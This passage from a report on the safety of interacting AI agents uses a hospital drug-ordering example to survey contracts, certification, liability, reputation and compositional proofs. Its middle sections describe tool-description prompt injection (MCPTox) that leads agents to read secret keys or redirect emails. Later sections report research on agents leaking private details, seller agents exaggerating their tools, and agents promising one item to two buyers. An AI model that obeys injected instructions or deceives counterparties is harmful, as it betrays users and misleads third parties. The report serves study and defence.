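If both hospitals order 60 vials, the condition in each implication is false, so both implications count as true. Each hospital has kept its contract, and the distributor has again promised 120 vials.

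*A Logical View of Composition* explains that this circular reasoning is not valid in general. It is valid when both guarantees are safety properties and some additional conditions hold. In this branch of logic, a safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens, so any violation occurs at a definite moment. In *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport replace the plain implication with the stricter requirement that the guarantee remain true at least one step longer than the assumption.

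In the hospital example, suppose the warehouse receives 100 vials each morning and each hospital orders once a day. On the first day, each hospital must order at most 50 vials, whatever the other does. On each later day, it must keep to that limit if the other hospital has done so on every previous day. Both therefore comply on day one. If both have complied through day *n*, both must also comply on day *n* + 1, so by induction they never order more than 100 vials together in a day.

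The induction doesn't work for promises that something will happen eventually. If each hospital promises to release its spare vials at some point after the other has done so, both can wait forever without breaking their promises. The constraint that available vials reach the patients who need them has this form unless somebody adds a deadline.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* deliberately uses circular assumptions. Each agent may rely on all the others to meet their obligations while it meets its own, and the obligations support one another as a single agreement. This suits a team whose designer writes all the obligations together, but independent hospitals would have to find one another and adopt the whole set.

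### Safety certificates for tractors and balers

Schneider and Trapp's *Conditional safety certification of open adaptive systems* (2013) describes one method for letting machines check such contracts themselves. An ordinary safety certificate covers a product whose configurations the certifier knows in advance. A conditional certificate lists the safety guarantees a product can give if other products meet certain demands, and the products evaluate these conditions when they connect.

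In agriculture, for example, a baler from one manufacturer can control the speed and steering of a tractor from another. Currently, the two manufacturers analyze each pair of models together, but there are too many pairs to analyze them all. With conditional certificates, the baler's manufacturer analyzes the hazards of automatic baling once, including a stationary tractor starting to move by itself. It then works out what any tractor would have to guarantee to prevent this.

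The baler's certificate contains several levels of guarantee, each with its own logical condition. A condition can combine requirements for other machines with evidence the machines gather on the spot, such as a sensor reading. When the farmer couples the machines, evaluation starts with the parts that depend on nothing else and works upward to the baling application. If the tractor meets the strictest requirements, the farmer can use full automation. If it meets none of the requirements, the baler falls back to a basic level that is always available, such as one without automatic steering.

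An ordering agent could have a similar fallback. Hospital A's agent could treat its vials as secured if it had a reservation number from the warehouse company. If it received only an A2A task marked "completed", it would keep looking for other suppliers.

The method requires an industry to agree in advance on a communication standard, a common list of functions and safety properties, and a common way to evaluate certificates. Experts or independent bodies have to check the arguments behind each certificate before issuing it. In the baling example, manufacturers have also agreed that the maker of the automatic application is responsible for the safety of the whole combination, so each combination has a responsible party even though nobody designed the two machines as a pair. The method suits industries that know in advance how their products might work together. Researchers have tested its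 engineering process in an agricultural feasibility study.

### Medical devices combined at the bedside

Hospitals face a similar problem with their equipment. EMBS, a society for engineers in medicine and biology, describes a scenario in which a nurse finds a patient dead the morning after a hip operation. The patient was connected to a morphine pump and ordinary monitors. An application that linked these devices might have stopped the morphine and called for help when the patient's breathing weakened.

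EMBS argues that such a connection is safe only if the manufacturers intended it. In one of its examples, a software update makes a weight scale export its readings in pounds instead of kilograms. The scale still reports the weight correctly, but an application that uses the figure to calculate chemotherapy doses could now prescribe an overdose. In the terms of contract theory, the application assumed a unit that the scale's manufacturer had never guaranteed.

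*A Development and Assurance Process for Medical Application Platform Apps* (Procter, 2016) concerns platforms that let hospitals assemble a system at the bedside from trusted components. Procter modified STPA into a method called SAFE (Systematic Analysis of Faults and Errors). STPA starts with the losses of a whole system, but with SAFE, analysts also consider how a component could contribute to harm regardless of its exact surroundings. They look separately at dangers that reach the component from outside and faults that arise within it. Procter used SAFE to analyze a pump and the application's control logic separately, then combined the results.

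Procter describes SAFE as only partially compositional and does not present it as a replacement for STPA. It is meant for a system's hardware and software, but its first activity still defines system-level losses and a control structure. Procter evaluated SAFE on the morphine application and proposed a study with other users. SAFE also depends on a common platform and a modeling language that describes the components and their errors in the same terms.

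Medical standards supply part of this vocabulary. *Unified Open Hardware Platform for Digital X-Ray Devices* (Durmaz, Brusan and Ozturk, 2020) describes a scale of interoperability from 0 to 5. At level 2, devices share a data format but not the meaning of the data. At level 3 they also share the meaning, and at level 4 an understanding of the context. An order for 18 that passes an automatic format check has reached only level 2. Durmaz and colleagues aim for level 4 in X-ray machines by sending every message through a central hub, which needs a separate interpreter for each vendor's type of device.

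One principle they cite from the standards is that connected equipment must not fail because of a message it receives. This principle needs no such agreement on meaning. A manufacturer can design its own device to meet it and test the device, whoever makes the other equipment.

### From hazard analysis to limits on an agent's tools

Researchers have begun to turn STPA's results into limits that an organization can enforce on its own AI agents. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to the user's colleagues, even though each tool has worked as intended.

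Doshi and colleagues first ask what each affected person values and define losses from the answers. One loss for the user is the disclosure of private information, which leads to the requirement that emails contain only essential details. A language model can try to follow this requirement, but nobody can prove that it always will. The researchers therefore translate the requirement into a precise rule: details of an event are private to everyone except its attendees, information derived from those details is at least as private, and no email may contain information private to its recipient.

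Software outside the agent would intercept each tool call and apply such rules. It could block an action, require one, allow one without confirmation or ask the user. Doshi and colleagues tested a formal model of the design with Alloy, a program that searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. Alloy quickly found leaks of private data in the model without the rules, but none once the rules were added. The agent could still reschedule meetings and notify attendees with the rules in place. The researchers had not yet built the software to enforce the rules in a real agent.

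Hospital A could use the same method to require its agent to look up the catalog's unit before every order, or to keep patients' names out of messages to the distributor. But software can enforce such rules only if it has information about which data is private and what each tool can do. Doshi and colleagues propose that MCP servers supply this information as labels. A company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but on an open market it would need a reason to trust other vendors' labels, such as certification or a list of approved vendors.

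*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies assume-guarantee contracts directly to agents. For example, a contract might assume that a policy service supplies valid authorization and guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit. A monitor compares the agent's tool calls with the contract while the agent runs. If the policy service fails to supply valid authorization, the assumption is false, and the agent can issue excessive refunds without violating the contract. An organization that wants its guarantee to hold even when the service fails needs another rule, such as one that forbids refunds without valid authorization.

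*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) distinguishes between keeping a contract and being safe. A proof can show that an agent's recorded payments stay within its budget, but not that the service charged no additional fees. The distributor could prove that it never promises more than the recorded stock, but the vials could still spoil in a broken refrigerator. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* therefore asks the parties to agree on which assumptions to accept, who takes responsibility for them and what happens if one fails.

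Combining contracts between language-model agents remains difficult. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that no study provides a general framework for verifying arbitrary systems of agents from their parts. Assume-guarantee contracts are standard for checking conventional programs that run at the same time, but a language model's output can differ from one run to the next. According to the survey, it is more practical to check the agents' message protocols, for instance to prove that agents can't block one another forever or gain privileges they shouldn't have.

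### Treating every counterparty as untrusted

An organization can avoid many assumptions about its counterparties by trusting none of them. Reid and colleagues recommend this for open environments because an agent there can't reliably tell a confused counterparty from a hostile one. They cite a test based on the game Werewolf, in which agents playing the deceivers won 70 percent of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players.

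Reid and colleagues suggest several controls that an organization can apply alone. It can give its agents so few tools that they can't cause serious harm even together, and restrict each agent to a narrow task with set procedures. It can decide in advance which counterparties its agents may deal with, how much may be at stake and when the agents must withdraw. Circuit breakers can set hard limits on an agent's speed and spending. The organization should also treat whatever a remote tool returns as data, and remove or isolate anything that looks like an instruction.

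Exposure limits give the clearest guarantees. If Hospital A pays no more than $5,000 in advance to any new supplier and has unsettled payments with at most four of them, it can lose no more than $20,000 in advance payments to fraud by those suppliers. This holds even if one criminal is running all four under different names. The limits don't guarantee that the hospital gets the drug.

An organization can also fail to keep its own guarantee. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company mistakenly authorizes its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 while the agent is negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. The company could have prevented this without any change by the seller if it had made the agent check again just before committing.

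Narrow agents are safer but less useful, since they can't handle requests their developers did not expect. Distrust also does not enforce limits on a shared total, because two perfectly defended agents can still order too much between them.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

Even single agents were poorly defended in 2025. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker could take over an agent by hiding instructions in an MCP tool's description. The agent reads these descriptions before it chooses a tool, so the attack can work even if the agent never calls the malicious one. For example, the description of a supposed security tool might tell the agent to read a private security key before any file operation. When the user later asks for a new file, the agent uses a legitimate tool to read the key.

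Wang and colleagues built 1,348 test cases from 45 real MCP servers and their 353 tools. In each case, they gave the agent the server's legitimate tools and one poisoned description, then a harmless user request. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called a legitimate tool to carry out the instruction hidden in the poisoned description.

Across 20 model settings, attacks succeeded in 36.5 percent of valid responses on average. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3 percent of cases, and attacks on it succeeded 34.3 percent of the time. More capable models were often more vulnerable, perhaps because they were better at following instructions. For Qwen3-32b, turning on step-by-step reasoning raised the attack success rate from 23.7 to 58.5 percent.

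Developers have since replaced these models, so the rates are not estimates for agents in late 2026. The study also tested models without the protection that Doshi and colleagues propose, a separate program that checks tool calls. On the other hand, Wang and colleagues did not adapt their attacks to particular defenses, whereas a determined attacker would.

More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists. Reid and colleagues cite 2026 research by Qu and others, who hid instructions in the documentation of "skills", add-ons that teach agents particular tasks. These attacks regularly got past the defenses of four major agent frameworks, and the public catalog of software vulnerabilities already includes confirmed real incidents. Reid and colleagues conclude that an organization can vet its own agents rigorously and still be vulnerable through infrastructure it doesn't own. A signature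 helps an agent check where a tool came from, but a signed description can still contain a harmful instruction.

The most successful attacks in MCPTox changed one detail of an action the user had requested, such as the recipient of an email. They worked 46.7 percent of the time on average. Hospital A could stop some of these attacks with a program that checks every delivery address against an approved list. But if a poisoned description made the agent order 60 vials instead of the 40 the pharmacist had asked for, the order would be within the hospital's limit and the program would let it through.

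## View four: many partial authorities, liability and reputation

An organization that protects its own agent well may still have little reason to care what the agent does to others. Hospital A loses nothing when its precautionary order leaves Hospital B short. Supporters of a fourth approach want to change this by giving organizations something to lose from unsafe conduct. Banks, insurers, courts, marketplaces and regulators would have overlapping powers over parts of what organizations do, and no single body would govern all the agents. The distributor keeps a running total of its promises because it could lose money, customers or access to payments if it breaks them.

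STAMP allows for this, since Leveson and Thomas count insurance, the courts and self-interest as forms of control. The best argument for the approach is that people have kept large shared systems in order this way for decades without anyone designing the whole.

### Ostrom's conditions for polycentric governance

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied many such polycentric systems and described them in her Nobel lecture, published as *Beyond Markets and States* (2010). One early case was a groundwater basin on the coast near Los Angeles. Cities, companies and other users pumped from it, each had a reason to pump more, and seawater was seeping in. The users negotiated limits, a court confirmed them, and an official called a watermaster reported how much each user had taken. Like the stock of vials, the basin was a single supply shared by many independent users.

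When Ostrom's team later compared American police departments, they found no case in which a large central department provided direct services, such as patrols, better than smaller departments serving similar neighborhoods. Larger organizations did better at some specialized work, such as running crime laboratories. Having overlapping bodies of different sizes can therefore be an advantage.

Ostrom did not find one set of rules that worked everywhere, but lasting arrangements tended to meet the same broad conditions. The lecture cites a review of more than 100 studies of shared resources, two-thirds of which supported this pattern. Agents on open networks meet only some of the conditions:

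| Ostrom's condition | Agents on open networks |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the users and the resource | Mostly unmet: anyone can publish an agent card, and sellers may not know who else sells the same stock |
| Rules that suit local conditions and match costs to benefits | Possible within one trade, such as medicines |
| Users can help change the rules | Met only for organizations that join a federation or standards body |
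| Accountable monitors watch the users and the resource | Partly met: software can log every message cheaply, but each organization keeps its own logs |
| Penalties start small and grow with repeated violations | Hard to apply if a violator can return under a new name |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Met in card payments, but in few other exchanges |
| Governments accept the users' right to make rules | Largely met through contract law, at least within one country |
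| Larger systems have several layers of governance | Mostly unmet |

To take part in polycentric governance, an agent has to connect to trusted shared services, find other agents that follow the same voluntary standards, and verify that they do. Reid and colleagues similarly find that many of the standards exist, but widely accepted services built on them do not.

The resource users Ostrom studied also had long relationships. A city can't easily move to another groundwater basin, so it has to live with its reputation among its neighbors. An agent's owner, by contrast, can abandon it and start another within minutes. Ostrom's cases show that a shared system can do without a single governor, but they are weaker evidence that this works when members can disappear.

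### Payment networks as a working case

Card payments come closer to the conditions agents face, because they connect millions of buyers and sellers who don't know one another. Mastercard's Agent Pay extends this system to AI agents. Mastercard registers and verifies an agent before it can pay, the cardholder has to authorize it, and the agent uses a token instead of the card number. According to Reid and colleagues, the merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank can each recognize that an agent made the purchase. In STAMP's terms, this gives three controllers a more accurate process model. Visa and Stripe launched similar services around the same time.

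The networks' private rulebooks also determine who bears a loss. Suppose an agent buys a $200 coat that never arrives. Under ordinary card rules, the cardholder complains to the bank that issued the card. That bank refunds the money and reclaims it from the merchant's bank, which takes it from the merchant. The merchant can contest the claim with evidence such as a delivery receipt, and the network decides cases the banks can't settle. If the merchant has gone bankrupt, the merchant's bank usually bears the loss, so that bank has a reason to check merchants before accepting them and to drop those with too many complaints.

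Changing who pays for losses can change behavior across a whole network. In October 2015, the American card networks moved liability for counterfeit cards used in stores to whichever side had not adopted chip technology. Visa later reported that counterfeit fraud had fallen by more than three-quarters at merchants that had upgraded. The change did not require anyone to design the merchants' systems for them. However, some criminals moved to online purchases, where the chip offered no protection.

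Agents will create disputes that these rules don't clearly cover. Suppose Hospital A paid by card and its agent ordered 18 vials when it meant to order 18 boxes. The hospital authorized the agent, and the distributor delivered what was ordered. Card disputes usually concern stolen cards, missing goods or goods that don't match their description, and this mistake doesn't fit neatly into any of those categories. The rulebook can make a distributor pay for a broken promise, but the hospital would still need the drug to treat its patients.

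A single card network is largely centralized because it writes the rules for everyone on it and can expel members, much like the marketplace operator in view one. The card system as a whole has several authorities because networks compete, banks set their own conditions and governments regulate them all.

### When a violation pays

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic logic of penalties in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Let *G* be the gain from a violation, *p* the chance of detection and *F* the penalty. For an owner who cares only about average profit, the violation pays when:

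*G* > *p* × *F*

Suppose the distributor gains $1,000 by promising vials it doesn't have, because the hospitals' agents then stop looking for other suppliers. If the chance of detection is 2 percent, the penalty has to exceed $1,000 ÷ 0.02, or $50,000, to make the false promise unprofitable. If the distributor also has to return the gain when caught, a penalty above $49,000 is enough.

The calculation depends on what the violator actually loses, whatever penalty the rules state. An agent's owner who can't be traced loses only the value of the identity the agent was using. If a new identity costs $5 and carries no reputation, the average loss is 10 cents:

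| What a caught violator loses | Average loss at 2 percent detection | Detection rate needed to deter a gain of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A penalty of $60,000 | $1,200 | Above 1.7 percent |
| A reputation worth $2,000 | $40 | Above 50 percent |
| An identity worth $5 | $0.10 | No rate is high enough |

Better monitoring doesn't help in the last case, because an owner who is certain to be caught still loses only $5. Cheap identities can also make detection harder. If an owner spreads 100 false promises across 100 agents, each agent gets only one complaint, and people may not notice the pattern.

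The formula assumes an owner who weighs costs and benefits. The distributor did not choose to confuse boxes with vials, so a penalty could not have deterred that mistake. Liability can still affect how much the distributor spends on preventing such mistakes, if someone can trace them to the distributor.

### Bonds, escrow and chains of liability

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents deposit a stake before they accept high-consequence tasks. If an independent AI overseer verifies that an agent acted maliciously or negligently, the stake goes to the harmed party or an insurance pool. If the stake is large enough, the owner can't escape the penalty by abandoning the agent.

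*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes how such a system could handle disputes. In the hospital example, the distributor would deposit a bond, and a smart contract would hold Hospital A's payment. The contract would treat the order as fulfilled unless the hospital challenged it within a set period by depositing a matching bond. If software couldn't settle the challenge, a panel of human experts or AI agents would decide who received the money. If an error came to light after the deadline, the distributor's reputation score would fall, but it would keep its bond.

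Requiring both sides to post a bond discourages false complaints, but a small hospital may not be able to afford one. The panel would also have trouble with the 18 boxes, because the two organizations' records match.

When agents delegate work to other agents, liability follows the contracts. If the warehouse company loses the vials, Hospital A claims against the distributor, which then claims against the warehouse company. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks" to keep long chains from obscuring responsibility. These are points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask its human principal for new authority. The distributor could not then blame a failed delivery on a subcontractor that the hospital had never heard of.

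But contracts don't cover everyone a transaction affects. Hospital B has no contract with Hospital A, so it has no contractual claim when Hospital A's precautionary order uses up the stock. A statutory duty or a fee could close this gap.

### Fees and auctions for scarce goods

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes charging agents for the harm they cause others. In its example, an agent that adds near-duplicate material to a shared database pays a higher fee because such material makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate. Similarly, the warehouse company could charge hospitals for each day they hold vials without using them, and raise the charge as stock runs low. Hospital A would then have a reason to release vials it didn't need, even if it knew nothing about Hospital B.

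A monetary fee favors wealthy hospitals. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider auctions in a special currency, with every user receiving the same amount. They draw on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's test of fairness, which an auction passes if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Hospitals could receive tokens in proportion to their number of patients and bid for vials. A hospital that exaggerated an emergency would then use up tokens it might need the next month.

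This begins to address the second constraint in the hospital example, that the drug reaches the patients who need it. The other views left that constraint largely to someone with medical authority. But a hospital with several emergencies in a row could run out of tokens while its patients still needed treatment. The hospital with the more capable agent might also bid more skillfully, a problem Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge.

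The paper proposes separate currencies and controlled exchanges to keep a crash among agents from spreading to the rest of the economy. Automated overseers would watch for fraud and instability, a second layer of software could freeze accounts or transactions, and people would review the hardest cases. No company could create this separation alone, because it depends on how everyone else connects their agents to ordinary markets. The paper recommends supervised pilot programs, and its design remains a proposal.

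### Insurers and licensed private regulators

Raising the chance of detection reduces the penalty needed to deter the distributor's false promise. At 20 percent, a penalty just above $5,000 would be enough. Insurers could do some of the checking because they pay when their customers' agents cause harm. Tomašev and colleagues expect them to set premiums according to risk and refuse cover to agents without adequate controls. If a marketplace required insurance, a distributor without a running total might be unable to trade there.

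Insurance can also weaken deterrence, since the insurer pays part of the penalty. The distributor still has a reason to be careful if its premium depends on how its agent behaves. But the insurer needs data on failures to set that premium, and few organizations publish any. Insurers also rely on losses being largely independent, but many agents run on the same few language models, so a single flaw could produce thousands of claims at once.

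*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, proposes a formal role for private inspectors. The government would set the outcomes it wants and license several private regulators, and companies that build or deploy AI would buy regulatory services from one of them. The regulators would compete on method and price, but each would keep its license only if it showed that it achieved the government's outcomes. For medicines, the government might require that no more than one promise in 10,000 fails for lack of stock. One regulator could require reservation numbers, while another could test agents with simulated orders.

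Hadfield and Clark developed the argument further in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), claiming that governments lack the technical methods to regulate AI well and have passed too many political choices to private standards bodies. Most members of these bodies' technical committees work for companies that will adopt the standards, and the public has to pay to read many of them. Under their proposal, private regulators would develop the methods, while elected governments would remain responsible for the outcomes.

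Companies may still choose the most lenient regulator. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that sold risky securities paid for the ratings. To prevent this, the government would have to measure results itself and actually withdraw licenses. Separate regulators could also miss failures that occur between companies. If two distributors sell from the same stock under different regulators, each could pass its own regulator's tests even though together they had promised more than the stock.

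American states have begun to build parts of such a system. California's governor signed two laws on AI audits in September 2026. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the first sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations, and the second requires a registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may conduct the audits that the second law covers. These audits assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so they would not necessarily cover its agents' dealings with agents elsewhere. A software industry association opposed the laws because they could add to a patchwork of rules, while OpenAI supported them. Fathom (2026), an organization that promotes independent verification, reports that a Virginia law directs a state commission to study the idea.

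### Reputation systems and Sybil attacks

Customers also punish bad conduct by going elsewhere, if they know about it. Tomašev and colleagues describe several ways for agents to build a record. A shared ledger could list completed and failed tasks, other organizations could sign statements about what an agent did well, or evaluators could score how safely it worked. New agents would face low spending caps and closer supervision, and these limits would loosen as their records improved. The caps reduce what a dishonest newcomer can gain, and the prospect of higher limits gives owners a reason to protect their agents' records.

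But the records can mislead. An agent can build a good score by accepting only easy tasks, and a competitor can report failures that never happened. Reid and colleagues add that when language models summarize other agents' reports, they tend to give praise too much weight compared with criticism.

The most serious weakness is the Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. The owner of a dishonest distributor could create three fake hospitals that praise it, and a real hospital would see what looked like three satisfied customers. The attack also defeats the token auction, because a hospital that registered three times would receive three allowances.

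In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the computer scientist John Douceur examined whether participants in a network could prevent this without a central authority to vouch for identities. One method is to make every identity prove that it has its own resources, for example by solving a computational puzzle within a time limit. Douceur showed why such tests fail:

- If an attacker has *r* times the computing power of the weakest participant the network accepts, it can pass as at least *r* participants, rounded down to a whole number. A test easy enough for a small hospital's server would let an attacker with 1,000 times the power create 1,000 identities.
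- If the network doesn't test all identities at the same time, the attacker can reuse the same computers and create as many as it likes.
- If the network accepts anyone whom *q* existing members vouch for, an attacker with *q* accepted identities can vouch for any number of new ones.

Douceur concluded that without a logically centralized authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about participants' resources and coordination. The result concerns telling identities apart, so it doesn't rule out systems that make each identity hard to obtain. But it is a serious problem for any system that uses the number of favorable reports as evidence of trustworthiness.

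Agents make it easy to create large numbers of identities. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 agents per identified owner. Reid and colleagues, who report these figures, treat them as some evidence of fabricated identities. The figures show that the number of agents is a poor guide to the number of people behind them, but not how many owners meant to deceive anyone, since a person can have many agents for legitimate reasons.

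### Tying agents to accountable owners

Supporters of this view reply that identity binding, as Chan and colleagues describe it, would link every agent to a person or company that can pay. *Distributional AGI Safety* makes identity binding a condition of entry to its proposed market. The owner of the three fake hospitals would then appear as one customer and would still owe a $60,000 penalty after switching agents, so the first row of the deterrence table would apply again. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a credential for this purpose that gives an agent permissions for a fixed period, though the owner can withdraw them earlier if the agent misbehaves.

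Someone still has to verify the owners, which brings back the central authority in Douceur's argument. Many organizations can fill this role, including governments that issue passports and banks that check their customers. But each marketplace has to decide which issuers to trust, and an attacker will look for the least careful issuer. Some projects try to prove that each account belongs to a different human by scanning people's irises or examining who vouches for whom. These checks suit consumers better than companies, because one person can control several companies.

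Identification also reduces anonymity, as Chan and colleagues warn, and sellers could use a record that connects all of a person's agents to learn how much that person is willing to pay. Tomašev and colleagues propose zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent prove a fact without revealing the information behind it. An agent could prove that it had enough money for a purchase without disclosing its budget, or that it belonged to a registered group without giving its name. But reputations can't form if nobody can connect one transaction to the next.

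The other drawback is reduced openness. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but Reid and colleagues note that agents people run on their own computers have no comparable issuer. They compare the missing service to Let's Encrypt, which made encrypted websites common by issuing free certificates automatically. Identities are also difficult to withdraw, because the issuer may not know everyone who relies on them. Credentials that expire quickly reduce this problem but are awkward for agents that run for months.

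A marketplace could limit both problems by asking for more identification for riskier actions. An anonymous agent might be allowed to compare prices, but an agent would need an accountable owner and a bond to reserve a scarce drug. If misconduct has a 2 percent chance of being detected, it takes a bond of just over $5,000 to deter misconduct that would gain $100. That may be too much for a small distributor, even if its 30 vials are the last ones available.

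## Do safe parts make a safe whole?

The four views differ in how much they rely on making each agent safe. Here, an agent is safe if it keeps its own guarantees whatever messages it receives, and a system is safe if it satisfies the constraints that prevent the loss. If safe agents always formed a safe system, each organization would only need to test its own agent, and marketplace rules, protocols and bonds would matter only for making sure it did. If safe agents can form an unsafe system, something also has to control their interactions.

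The views lead to different expectations about what an investigator would find after an accident:

| View | Expected finding | Finding that would count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| One body is responsible for the whole | Each agent worked as specified, and nobody had examined the combination | Most accidents trace back to one faulty agent |
| Protocols carry the constraints | A message broke a rule that software could have checked | Valid messages caused the harm, and no practical rule would have blocked them |
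| Each organization guarantees its part | An agent broke its guarantee, or someone relied on a false assumption | Every guarantee held and the system still failed |
| Many partial authorities and liability | Whoever caused the harm did not have to pay for it | The harm continues even though the organization responsible pays |

The two hospitals each kept a promise to order at most 60 vials, yet their combined orders exceeded the stock. A system can therefore fail even when every guarantee holds. The example doesn't show how often this happens or how much of it better guarantees could prevent.

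### Proofs about combinations of agents

Suppose one agent can reveal which drug went to which hospital bed, and another can reveal who is in each bed. Neither agent alone can disclose a patient's treatment, but anyone who can question both can work it out. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that this can happen whenever a forbidden result requires two capabilities together. If each capability depends on only one other, at least one of the agents can reach alone any result that the two can reach together, so testing each agent separately is enough.

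The paper concludes that better component design can't fix the problem. This is true if the only test is whether an agent can reach the forbidden result by itself. A stricter local rule would work, such as forbidding the first agent to reveal deliveries broken down by bed to anyone. But then the agent couldn't answer a pharmacist with a good reason to ask.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs agents *α*₁, *α*₂, … and partners *β*₁, *β*₂, …. Each is safe alone, meaning it never calls a dangerous program on any input. A pair (*α*ᵢ, *β*ⱼ) is unsafe exactly when *i* = *j*.

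Therefore, no list of approved agents can allow every safe pair and block every unsafe one. The pairs (*α*₁, *β*₂) and (*α*₂, *β*₁) are safe, so the list would have to include all four agents. But it would then also allow (*α*₁, *β*₁), which is unsafe. A shorter list can block all the unsafe pairs, but only by blocking some safe ones too.

*AgentRFC* (2026) explains that security properties that hold for two protocols separately can fail when software connects them. For example, a tool protocol may pass on a tool's output without filtering it. If a bridge feeds that output into a delegation protocol, text written by a stranger could lead one agent to give another too much authority. Someone who analyzed either protocol alone would miss this, so organizations that use MCP and A2A together also need to examine the connection between them.

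### Failures between agents with one owner

These proofs show what can go wrong but not how often it does. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined 1,642 records of agent teams at work in seven software frameworks. About 32 percent of the failures arose in interactions between agents, such as when an agent withheld information that another needed, ignored what another had told it or failed to ask about something unclear. The rest came from the design of the system or from poor checking of the results.

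In one run, an agent knew the required username format but did not tell the supervising agent, which did not ask and kept failing to log in. This resembles the confusion over 18 boxes, although here one designer had set up both agents. All the agents in a run used the same model, so the study can't show how much worse such failures get when the agents have different makers and owners.

Cemri and colleagues also found that better communication protocols are often not enough to fix such failures. *ToMAS* (2026), a follow-up benchmark, reports that agents often exchange messages successfully but still fail to combine what each knows. A protocol can deliver the hospital's unit to the distributor's agent, but it can't ensure that the agent uses it.

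Teams can also behave worse than their members alone. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared single agents with teams running the same model on 12 tasks, ten in consultancy and two in software. The teams achieved more of the business goals but followed the behavioral guidelines less closely. The agents in each team shared a goal, so a conflict between owners can't explain the result. But the researchers designed the tasks to create tension between goals and guidelines, and the difference may be smaller in ordinary work.

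A single hostile member can do more damage. In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) added one adversary to groups of agents that debated their answers. The adversary's confident, misleading arguments lowered the groups' accuracy by 10 to 40 percent and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30 percent. Adding agents or rounds of debate did not reliably help.

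Ko and colleagues (2026) found in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities* that an agent representing others became less accurate as it faced more adversaries, more capable peers and longer arguments. In both studies, one research team controlled every agent, but the results still suggest that an organization will overestimate how well its agent performs among strangers if it tests the agent only with cooperative partners.

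### Sellers that exaggerate

More relevant evidence comes from 2026 experiments that put different companies' models on opposite sides of a trade. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a market in which ten real data tools competed for buyers over MCP. A buyer agent received a question, such as the bestseller rank of an Amazon product, and chose a tool by reading the tools' descriptions. Each tool had a seller agent, which saw how often buyers had picked each tool and could rewrite its own tool's description. The seller's only instruction was to get its tool selected more often.

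The researchers had already run every tool on every question, so they knew which choices would have produced an answer. On Amazon, random choices would have succeeded 28 percent of the time and perfect choices 98 percent. With the vendors' original descriptions, buyers succeeded on 87 to 89 percent of questions.

The buyers used models from Anthropic or OpenAI, and the sellers in each market used one of five models from five companies. With all five, sellers began to advertise data that their tools mostly failed to return. With four of them, the exaggeration stayed mild and buyers did about as well as before. With the fifth, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, buyers' success rate in the Amazon market fell to about 30 percent. In a second market, for Instagram data, it fell from 77 to 40 percent. The tool descriptions had become so similar that buyers picked the first tool on the list 61 to 79 percent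 of the time.

These sellers did what their owners asked, and in doing so harmed buyers they never dealt with. Testing how well an agent served its owner would not have revealed the problem, but checking the same agent's claims against what it had seen would have, because the sellers had seen a sample of their tool's output and many of their claims contradicted it. Tang and colleagues propose a test of this kind, which gives a model accurate information about a product and a reason to exaggerate, then counts the claims that the information contradicts.

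The results therefore give some support to relying on local guarantees, if those guarantees protect outsiders as well as the agent's owner. When the researchers added one sentence telling the Gemini sellers to claim only what their tools returned, the sellers exaggerated only mildly. But each vendor writes its own agent's instructions and may leave that sentence out. A marketplace operator could instead publish what each tool returned, so buyers would not have to trust the sellers.

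The agents in this experiment had different makers, but one team of researchers ran them all, and no vendor's income was at stake. All ten sellers in a market used the same model, so the experiment doesn't show whether an honest seller could keep its customers when competing with sellers that exaggerate.

### Sellers that promise the same item twice

In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the distributor's double promise. They simulated second-hand markets in which 100 agents traded for invented owners. After 30 simulated days, they copied each market, gave 20 of the agents a model to test, left the other 80 on the original model and continued the simulation for another week. They tested five models in each of three markets. Six of the 15 combinations mixed models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, and the other nine each used models from a single maker.

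Accepting an offer in these markets did not reserve the item, so a seller could promise one tablet to two buyers. All five tested models did this under ordinary instructions. The researchers counted 71 attempts under those instructions and 107 when they gave the agents sales targets and deadlines. The other agents provided little protection. In the original 30-day markets, 353 double promises reached another participant, and 350 of them continued to the last stage the researchers tracked.

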